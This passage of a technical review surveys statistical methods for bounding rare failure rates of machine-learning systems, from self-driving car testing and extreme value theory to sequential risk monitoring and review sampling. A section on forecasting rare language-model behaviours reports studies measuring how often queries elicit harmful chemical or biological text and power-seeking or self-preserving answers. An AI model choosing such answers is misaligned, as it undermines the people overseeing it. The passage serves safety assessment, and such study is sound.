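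The statistical model includes the probability that one failure immediately follows another. Suppose this probability is 11/12, so that failures come in bursts averaging 12 frames. A detector that fails on one frame in 1,000 then starts a new burst about once in 12,000 frames. Ruling out such a detector with 95% confidence takes about 35,900 consecutive clean frames, compared with 2,995 if frames were independent. Even 35,900 frames are too few if they all come from one easy road on a clear afternoon.

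A safer approach is to count each encounter with a pedestrian, or each complete drive, as one trial. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor rather than each sensor reading, but acknowledge that successive decisions may still not be independent. Independence is easier to defend for a reactor protection system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers it reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between demands.

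### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers also have evidence from before the test, such as proofs about the design and the record of similar systems. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

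Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. It considers every distribution consistent with those statements and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. They set the required limit p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, the rate for American drivers in 2013. The assessor makes two statements:

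- There is a probability θ that the car meets a stricter engineering goal ε, which is 100 times safer than human drivers.
- The car's fatality rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because of causes such as tyre failure.

After n miles without a fatality, the least favourable prior is one in which the car either just meets the engineering goal or just misses the required limit. The confidence that the car meets the required limit is then

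θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table shows how many fatality-free miles are needed for 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Confidence in the engineering goal before testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary binomial calculation requires 275 million miles, so in this example prior evidence reduces testing only if it justifies a confidence of about 50% or more. Prior confidence of 90% cuts the required miles by three-quarters, but most of the support for the claim then comes from the prior, since 69 million failure-free miles alone would give only 53% confidence. The method can't support a limit below the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor hasn't stated how likely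 such low rates are.

The prior therefore needs strong evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem and look up how many similarly verified systems later proved free of safety faults. Simulated driving without failures can add to this evidence. The record is less encouraging for learned components. Salako and Muhammad cite several studies in which leading pedestrian detectors made errors, as evidence that an assessor can rule out a zero failure rate. The same studies make it hard to justify 90% confidence that a new detector fails less than once in a billion decisions.

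A prior that reduces the testing needed when no failures occur can increase the testing needed after one. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one fatality would need 3.9 billion miles in total, even if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that it meets the goal. With a uniform prior, which gives almost the same answer as the binomial formula, it would need 1.15 billion. After a fatality, the least favourable prior assumes that a car meeting the goal would have a fatality rate of only 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A fatality would then be almost impossible for such a car, so a single one is strong evidence that the car misses the goal. If the assessor could justify a minimum rate of 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

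Salako and Muhammad find an even stronger effect when they apply the method to a runtime monitor, counting both missed dangers and false alarms as failures. If an assessor can justify a minimum for the combined failure rate but not for each type, the least favourable prior can rule out one type of error for a good monitor. A single error of that type then reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation can restore it.

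If the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover after a failure, but slowly. In one example, a monitor that fails after about 900 billion clean decisions needs another 10 trillion to restore confidence. Ignoring the type of error would make the number of further decisions required about a thousand times smaller, which is falsely optimistic.

Doubts about independence can also limit what testing achieves. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor who isn't certain that decisions are independent at first gains confidence as clean decisions accumulate. Eventually that confidence falls towards zero, because the least favourable explanation for a very long clean run is that conditions have stayed easy. Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors need enough confidence in a system before testing starts, since otherwise even good results will eventually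 make them less confident in it.

### Weighting tests by operational profile

Another way to get more from limited data is to test many small variations of each labelled input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine such tests with an operational profile in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
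2. Estimate from existing data how often inputs in use will fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the network gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its expected frequency and add up the results.

The table compares the method's estimates with the networks' error rates on ordinary test data.

| Data | Test error | Method's estimate |
|---|---|---|
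| Two-dimensional points from an industry challenge | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 (small photos) | 8.5% | 23.4% |

For the challenge data, the method gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.49% at 97.5% confidence, barely above its estimate. But the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong. The method assumes that its data represent actual use. If the test points do too, the test error is a direct estimate of the same failure rate, and the upper limit is probably much too low.

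One likely reason is how the method treats cells without labelled data. It samples inputs from each such cell and takes the network's most common answer as correct, so a cell where the network is always wrong counts as having no errors. This would explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions.

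Images are harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues compressed the digits to 8 dimensions and the photos to 16, then tested only the most frequently used cells. For the photos, this took about 43 hours for 23,000 cells. In both image collections, small random changes exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed, though these changes may not resemble natural differences in lighting or camera angle.

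*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and develops safety-argument templates for it, with case studies on underwater and ground vehicles. Untested cells make it hard to support claims about rare failures. If the tested cells cover 99% of expected use and the developer cautiously assumes that the network always fails in the rest, the bound cannot fall below 1%. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the tested cells would have to cover more than 99.99% of use, and the developer would need evidence that the operational profile is accurate to that level.

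## Can scores from ordinary operation predict failures never observed?

When analysts only count failures, a car that stops just short of a pedestrian is treated the same as one that never meets a pedestrian, although the near miss is a warning. If a score measures how close each case came to failure, an analyst can fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the point where failures begin. This can give an estimate far below one failure in 1,000 from a few hundred tests, while direct counting would need thousands. However, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a region with no data.

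### Normally distributed scores

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) applies this idea to classifiers that choose between two classes according to whether a score is above or below zero. One example is a classifier for breast tumours. If malignant samples should score above zero, a malignant sample that scores below zero is a missed cancer. If malignant scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a miss is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

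The analyst has to estimate μ and σ from test data, so the method allows for sampling error in four steps:

1. Calculate a lower limit on the mean, μ_low, that has a probability γ of being wrong.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the standard deviation, σ_high, that has a probability η of being wrong.
3. Assume that the classifier always fails if either limit is wrong. The limit on the failure rate is then Φ(−μ_low/σ_high) × (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γ + η − γη.
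4. Choose the γ and η that make this limit smallest.

The result is a single number with no separate confidence level. Günther and Liggesmeyer call it an "estimated upper bound" because the derivation requires an average over all possible test sets, and they use the value from their one test set instead. In simulations, the bound fell below the true failure rate only about six times in a million, but all the simulated scores were normally distributed.

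On the tumour data, the classifier missed 1 of 120 malignant samples. The normal curve gave an estimated error rate of 1.6% and an upper limit of 6.4%. Both this limit and the ordinary binomial bound are almost exactly the same once the chance that the bound is wrong is added to each, so assuming normality did not improve the limit here. The classifier misclassified 10 of 222 benign samples, or 4.5%, but the normal curve predicted 3.0%. The benign scores had failed a test for normality, and Günther and Liggesmeyer conclude that the method does not work unless scores are normally distributed.

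The method is more useful when failures are too rare to count, but its results then depend far more on the shape of the score distribution's tail. The table compares normally distributed scores with scores that have a slightly heavier tail (Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation).

| Distance from the mean to the failure threshold | Failures per million, normal scores | Failures per million, heavier tail |
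|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 22,750 | 24,700 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 3,660 |
| 4 standard deviations | 32 | 600 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.3 | 115 |

Suppose 10,000 test scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The method then gives a limit of about one failure per million. With the heavier tail, the true rate is 115 per million, and the test still has a 32% chance of producing no failures. If it produces none, the binomial bound is 300 per million, which is correctly above the true rate. The limits on μ and σ don't fix the method's error, because they allow for error in those two parameters but not in the shape of the curve.

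A normality test on 10,000 scores would detect that heavier tail, but it can miss a small group of hard cases. If one case in 2,000 came from a group with an average score of 2 instead of 5, the classifier would fail about 12 times per million, and the scores would usually pass the test. Günther and Liggesmeyer leave open how close to normal the scores have to be.

### The generalised Pareto tail

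Extreme value theory models only the tail of a distribution, which avoids assuming a shape for the whole. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) introduces it with the example of coastal barriers. Their designers may have ten years of sea-level records and need to know the highest level to expect in a hundred years.

The analyst chooses a threshold u, keeps only the scores above it and records by how much each one exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough. If failure begins at a score of c, the estimated failure rate per observation is

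ζ × (1 + ξ(c − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where ζ is the share of observations above u, σ now sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes exp(−(c − u)/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail that ends at a finite score.

Small changes in ξ greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose that 1% of observations exceed u, σ is 0.1, and failure begins 0.7 above u. The formula gives 50 failures per million observations if ξ is 0.1, 9 if it is 0, and 0.06 if it is −0.1. If ξ is −0.2, the tail ends before the failure point, so the estimate is zero.

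The estimate of ξ depends on the threshold. A low threshold lets ordinary cases determine the shape of the tail, while a high one leaves few data to fit. Analysts usually estimate ξ at many thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimate stays roughly constant. Åsljung warns that this choice can be difficult in practice and often relies on experience.

### Near misses on the road

Traffic researchers have used this method to estimate how often cars crash from how often they nearly crash. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of near-miss measure greatly affects the answer. They compared two measures for rear-end collisions:

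- **Time to collision** is the time until impact if both vehicles continue as they are. A collision happens at zero.
- **Brake threat number** is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking available, which they take as 9.82 m/s². Above 1, braking can't prevent the collision.

A car closing at 20 metres per second on a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead has two seconds to collision and a brake threat number of 0.51. A car moving at 1 metre per second towards a bumper 2 metres away also has two seconds to collision, but its brake threat number is 0.025.

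The data came from test drivers who covered about 250,000 km, mainly in Germany and Sweden. The researchers used human drivers so they could check the results against German crash statistics, which imply that a driver causes about one rear-end collision per 3.85 million km. To keep the events roughly independent, they took peaks in brake threat number at least 30 seconds apart, which gave about 130,000 peaks. They checked the most extreme peaks on video.

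The estimates based on time to collision implied that the cars would never have a rear-end collision. The estimated ξ was between −0.17 and −0.19, and even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval never reached zero seconds. Most of the extreme events happened below 36 km/h, where drivers routinely get close to the car in front without much danger.

Brake threat number gave more plausible results, but they varied with the threshold. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018), in *TRUST-ME*, the report of the research project, include an analysis of the same data with three thresholds that all looked reasonable:

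| Threshold | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| 0.206 | 1.5 million km |
| 0.26 | 5.7 million km |
| 0.351 | over 10 billion km |

The middle threshold comes closest to the crash statistics, but a developer testing a new automated car would have no such statistics to guide the choice. These estimates are not bounds, but the analysis also gives confidence limits. At the middle threshold, the distance between collisions is at least 830,000 km with 95% confidence. Showing this by direct counting would take about 2.5 million km without a collision, ten times as much driving as the analysis used. However, the limit takes the threshold and the Pareto shape as given. At the highest threshold the limit is 2.8 million km, so a developer who chose the threshold after seeing the results could more than triple the claimed distance.

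Later work uses both measures. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, apply brake threat number to Volvo field data and choose the threshold using several criteria. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the Pareto tail to time-to-collision data. Time to collision can work in other settings. Nilsson and colleagues cite an experiment with almost 1,300 simulated overtaking manoeuvres, in which the estimate based on it was close to the actual number of head-on crashes. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), researchers have also used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

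### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query that has never produced a harmful answer can still have a measurable elicitation probability, which is analogous to a near miss.

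The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in a test. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for a common type of tail, the Gumbel type. Extending the line gives the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set.

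For example, suppose that the worst 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 1%. On the fitted line, −log p falls by a third for each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared those forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers.

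The tail method's forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so its remaining errors must have been very large. Forecasts from larger tests were better, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000.

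Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer across a deployment would contain the harmful text. These forecasts, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

The errors were smaller in a test of whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.06 orders of magnitude. It was 0.19 for questions on which no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the ones where a developer needs a forecast.

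All these forecasts are estimates. The tail method underestimated the worst query's elicitation probability 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. A developer could multiply each forecast by a safety factor based on past errors, but would have to argue that errors on known behaviours are typical of errors on new ones.

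Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. They point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, but they didn't test the method under such a shift.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation predicts failures from cases that didn't fail. Importance sampling instead alters a simulator so that it produces failures often, then corrects for the alteration. If ordinary operation produces an input x with probability p(x) and the altered simulator produces it with probability q(x), each failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulations.

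Suppose a simulated car leaves its lane whenever a gust from the left exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, and gusts follow a normal distribution. This happens 3.4 times per million gusts. If the analyst shifts the distribution's mean to 4.5 standard deviations, half of the simulations end in failure. With 10,000 simulations, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2% of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 600 million simulations for the same precision.

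But suppose the car also leaves its lane when a gust from the right exceeds 4 standard deviations. This adds 32 failures per million, and the shifted simulator will practically never produce one. The estimate would still be 3.4 per million with a standard error of 2%, although the true rate is ten times higher. The standard error reflects only the kinds of failure the shifted simulator produces. A confidence limit calculated from it is therefore a bound only if the analyst can show that no important type of failure is missing, and even then it applies only to the simulated world.

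The same problem arises with language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how often a model's preferred next token (a word or part of a word) is a specific token, given inputs from a known distribution. They note that if ordinary sampling finds no examples, it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare three approaches on small models, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵:

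- **Importance sampling over input text** is unbiased in principle, but for the rarest tokens it often finds no input that triggers them and returns zero.
- **Recombining activations** splits the model's internal state for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder turns 1,000 inputs into a million artificial cases. This treats the two parts as independent, which they generally aren't, and it tends to overestimate rare events.
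- **Multilevel splitting**, the approach that Parulekar and Liu propose, works in stages, like subset simulation. It samples from a fitted model of the internal states, so any mismatch between that model and the real states biases the result.

The best method depended on how much weight each kind of error received. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because it usually erred by overestimating. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such an estimator may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. However, its tendency to overestimate does not make its estimates upper bounds, because any particular estimate could still be too low.

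Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, tested subset simulation on adaptive cruise control with other cars cutting in. Every near-miss measure gave a result fairly close to the actual failure rate. The choice of measure mattered less than in extrapolation because subset simulation uses a measure only to rank cases and then simulates real failures. Extrapolation with extreme value theory also depends on the measure's exact values, which determine the shape of the tail.

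### When extreme cases have different causes

Extrapolation works only if extreme scores lead to failure by the same mechanism as moderate ones. Nilsson and colleagues suspect their test drivers did not fully meet this condition. Brake threat numbers above about 0.4 departed from the curve fitted to lower ones, perhaps because people drive differently in an emergency. This would also explain why the three thresholds gave such different results.

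They describe a clearer failure in an earlier study of ordinary drivers, which recorded 14 rear-end collisions and 384 near-collisions. Extrapolating from the near-collisions underestimated the collision rate by a factor of 175. Almost all the collisions happened in slow-moving traffic, while the near-collisions happened in free-flowing traffic. Poor radar data, which left only 29 usable near-collisions, may also have contributed to the error.

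Developers can partly check the assumption by fitting the tail to moderate scores and comparing its predictions with the number of higher scores they observed. They can also examine whether the most extreme cases have the same causes as the moderate ones. Neither check covers scores beyond the highest one observed.

Many runtime monitors have a more basic problem, because their scores have no failure point to extrapolate to. In Günther and Liggesmeyer's method, crossing zero is itself the error, and a brake threat number of 1 has a physical meaning. But no value of a novelty score marks the start of failure, so extrapolating it predicts only how often very unfamiliar inputs will occur. Confidence scores have a similar problem, because a detector that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a statue fails without producing a low score.

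The method also can't account for causes that don't affect the score until it is too late. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of a failed electronic control unit, which may cause a crash without any earlier near misses. They say developers have to show separately that such causes are rare enough. The limit on the total failure rate is then the extrapolated limit plus a limit on the rate of failures from these other causes.

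If the developer's only evidence about the other causes is the test drive itself, 250,000 km without a collision limits them to one collision per 83,000 km at 95% confidence. This rate is ten times the extrapolated limit of one per 830,000 km, so adding the two gives a total of about one per 76,000 km. Extrapolation supports a stronger claim only if the developer has further evidence, such as hardware reliability data, that the other causes are much rarer.

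## Can a bound be checked while the system is in use?

A system in service soon handles more demands than any pre-release test, so its operating record should show whether a failure-rate bound still holds. But developers want to check that record every day, and an ordinary statistical test allows for only one look. They also seldom know which outputs were failures, because nobody checks most of them.

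### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary test applies to a single sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Ten monthly tests on fresh data have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the system never gets worse.

Repeatedly testing the same growing sample has a similar effect. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recalculated a conventional 90% lower limit as up to 1,000 results came in. The limit had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs. An analyst can divide the permitted chance of error among the tests, but each test then requires stronger evidence, which delays genuine alarms.

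### Testing by betting

A newer approach treats monitoring as a gambling game. The analyst starts with a value of 1 and bets that the failure rate is above its limit ε. After each demand, the analyst multiplies the current value by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The stake λ can change from one demand to the next, but the analyst has to choose it before seeing the outcome.

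With a limit of 10% and a stake of 2, each failure multiplies the value by 2.8 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.8. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the value doesn't grow on average. If the true rate is lower, the value tends to shrink. Here is a short sequence in which the system does badly:

| Demand | Outcome | Multiplier | Running value |
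|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Failure | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | Failure | 2.8 | 5.02 |
| 5 | Failure | 2.8 | 14.05 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.8 | 11.24 |
| 7 | Failure | 2.8 | 31.47 |

For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the analyst raises the alarm when the value reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Here that happens on the seventh demand.

The 5% applies to the whole test, however often the analyst looks. Suppose the failure rate is within its limit and the analyst stops as soon as the value reaches 20. No stopping rule can make an unfavourable game profitable, so the average final value is still at most 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. This result is called Ville's inequality.

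### Average risk and current risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of test to deployed models. They wanted an alarm only for harmful shifts, those that raise the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method uses labelled data collected before release to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, then keeps updating a lower limit on the error rate in use. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. In a test with distorted handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion.

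The software library MAPIE includes a version of the method. In its example *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper limit on the error rate before release is 8% and the alarm threshold is 13%. The monitor raises no alarm on a stable stream of 800 cases, detects an abrupt change soon after it happens and takes longer to detect a slow drift. No alarm means only that the evidence hasn't shown an error rate above 13%. A developer who has claimed a limit of 8% would have to set the alarm threshold at 8% to check that claim.

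When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since the start, which can hide a recent increase. If a system fails on 0.05% of its first 10,000 demands and on 1% after that, its average failure rate stays below 0.1% for another 555 demands.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the current risk has exceeded its limit at any step. The method runs a separate bet for each possible setting of the model's decision threshold. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift and doesn't require cases to be independent, but it needs a loss that stays between fixed limits and the correct answer after every decision. The false alarm guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

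They tested the method with a risk limit of 10% and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. In one task, a model had to reject photos of house numbers mixed in with ordinary photos, and the share of house numbers rose either suddenly or in stages. The other tasks used satellite images from later years than the training data and readings from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. The table gives the average number of steps between the violation and the alarm, with one labelled case per step.

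| Change in conditions | Delay using all past results | Delay using the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in house numbers | 91 | 90 |
| Stepwise rise in house numbers | 563 | 349 |
| Later satellite images | 262 | 239 |
| Worn turbine compressor | 1,416 | 394 |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in these tests. A simple running average over the last 50 cases was faster on the stepwise rise, with a delay of 77 steps, but it exceeded the permitted false alarm rate at 71% of the thresholds. Most of the delay after the sudden jump probably comes from a start-up period of 100 steps, during which the monitor raises no alarms.

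Late changes take longer to detect because of the good results before them. With the fixed stake in the worked example, three failures in a row would raise an alarm at the start, but after 50 correct outputs it would take 14. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by betting nothing while the average of past results is below the limit. However, that average rises slowly after a long good period, which is why a window of recent results helped so much with the turbine.

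Windows increase the risk of false alarms if the analyst also drops old results from the running value itself. Doing so amounts to starting a new test at every step, each with its own chance of a false alarm. For tests restarted this way, Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a guarantee of at least 1/δ steps on average before a false alarm, where δ is the chance of a false alarm allowed for each test. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 steps.

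### Reviewing cases that the monitor did not flag

All these tests require a record of which outputs failed, and so does CUBICS when it updates its estimates from field data. Many organisations review only the cases that their monitor flags, so they never see the failures it misses.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while a person who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and failures on a few fixed checks. A language model that scored the chatbot noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 later conversations, but the gate did not receive those notes.

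Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases and its monitor flags 1,080. Reviewers check every flag and find 80 failures. Unknown to them, another 20 failures are among the 998,920 unflagged cases, so the monitor's miss rate is 20%.

If the reviewers also check 3,000 unflagged cases at random, they have a 94% chance of finding no failures. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.001 on the failure rate among unflagged cases, at 95% confidence. Nearly 1,000 missed failures could therefore remain, and the miss rate could be as high as 93%.

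### Sampling more heavily where scores are high

When reviewers choose cases at random, most of the cases they check almost certainly went well. They can find more failures by checking a larger share of the cases with suspicious scores. To keep the estimate unbiased, they count each failure found as 1 divided by the probability of selecting that case.

Suppose 18 of the 20 missed failures are among the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged cases. Reviewers check 2,000 of those cases and 1,000 of the other 988,920, so each failure they find counts as 5 in the first group and 989 in the second. The standard error of the estimated number of missed failures is then 45, compared with 81 under random review.

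This works only if the scores are informative. If all 20 missed failures had unremarkable scores, the standard error would rise to 141, much higher than with random review. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops a general version of the method, which selects cases in proportion to a model's uncertainty and uses the model's predictions for the rest. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy, partly because some selection probabilities become extreme.

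As with the other weighting methods, every case must also have some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates how much of what people view on a content platform breaks its rules. It selects items according to their number of views multiplied by a model's score, and gives every item, even one without a score, a minimum probability of selection.

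A better estimate doesn't always give a tighter bound. If the reviewers find no failures among the 1,000 less suspicious cases they check, up to 0.3% of all the less suspicious cases could still be failures, or nearly 3,000 cases. That is three times the limit from a random review of 3,000 cases. To tighten the upper bound, the reviewers need either to check more of the less suspicious cases or to have separate evidence that such cases rarely fail.

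### Prediction-powered monitoring

A second model can label far more outputs than people can, but it makes errors. Prediction-powered methods use human labels to correct for these errors. Suppose the second model labels 0.5% of a large set of outputs as failures. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, people label 8 as failures and the model labels 5, a difference of 0.3% of the sample. Adding this difference to 0.5% gives a corrected estimate of 0.8%.

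*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how bad the second model is. In the paper's experiments, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%.

In a test with gradually noisier images, the risk crossed its threshold at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm around step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one around step 800. For a language model answering increasingly hard questions, the risk crossed the threshold at step 280, and the new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The delay was shorter when the second model was more accurate. On average, the alarm came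 at step 450 with the strongest second model and at step 509 with the weakest.

An inaccurate second model can make detection slower than it would be with the true labels alone. The corrected estimate for a single step can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the test has to allow for this wider range. Zhang, Cai and colleagues show that the second model helps only if it reduces the variance enough to outweigh the effect of the wider range.

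The method also doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. If people check 3,000 outputs and agree with the second model on every one, that model could still be missing failures in about one in 1,000 outputs.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes monitoring without true labels from operation. According to Zhang, Cai and colleagues, the false alarm guarantees of such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. In their test with noisy images, another label-free monitor never raised an alarm.

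### From a flag rate to a failure rate

If nobody reviews any cases, a developer can still try to work out the failure rate from the flag rate and the monitor's known error rates. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Flags come from detected failures and false alarms, so

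flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example with 1,080 flags in 1,000,000 cases, the flag rate is 0.00108. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, the estimated failure rate is 0.00008 / 0.799, or 0.0001. If the specificity is really 0.9989, the estimate is slightly negative, which in practice means zero. If it is 0.9991, the estimate is about 0.0002.

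Nearly all the flags in this example are false alarms, so a tiny percentage error in the expected number of false alarms is larger than the number of failures. Measuring the specificity to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence would take about 380,000 labelled acceptable cases. If developers could label that many representative cases, they could count the failures directly. They would expect to find about 38, which gives an upper bound of about 0.00013 on the failure rate.

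Medical studies have had the same problem. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for Covid-19 antibodies, and 1.5% tested positive. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), the test had given 3 false positives in 371 samples known to be negative. A false positive rate of 2% would be compatible with that result and could account for every positive in the study. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) likewise found that the data could not rule out a prevalence of zero. The Santa Clara researchers later increased the number of known negatives to 3,324.

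*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with even fewer known negatives. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction cannot recover anything from a monitor that never raises a flag, like the chatbot's quality gate.

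Reviewing the flags removes most of the dependence on specificity. If reviewers have confirmed 80 failures among the flags, dividing by a sensitivity of 0.8 gives 100 failures in total. With a sensitivity of 0.4, the total would be 200. Reviewers can't estimate the sensitivity from flagged cases alone, so they again need information about the unflagged ones.

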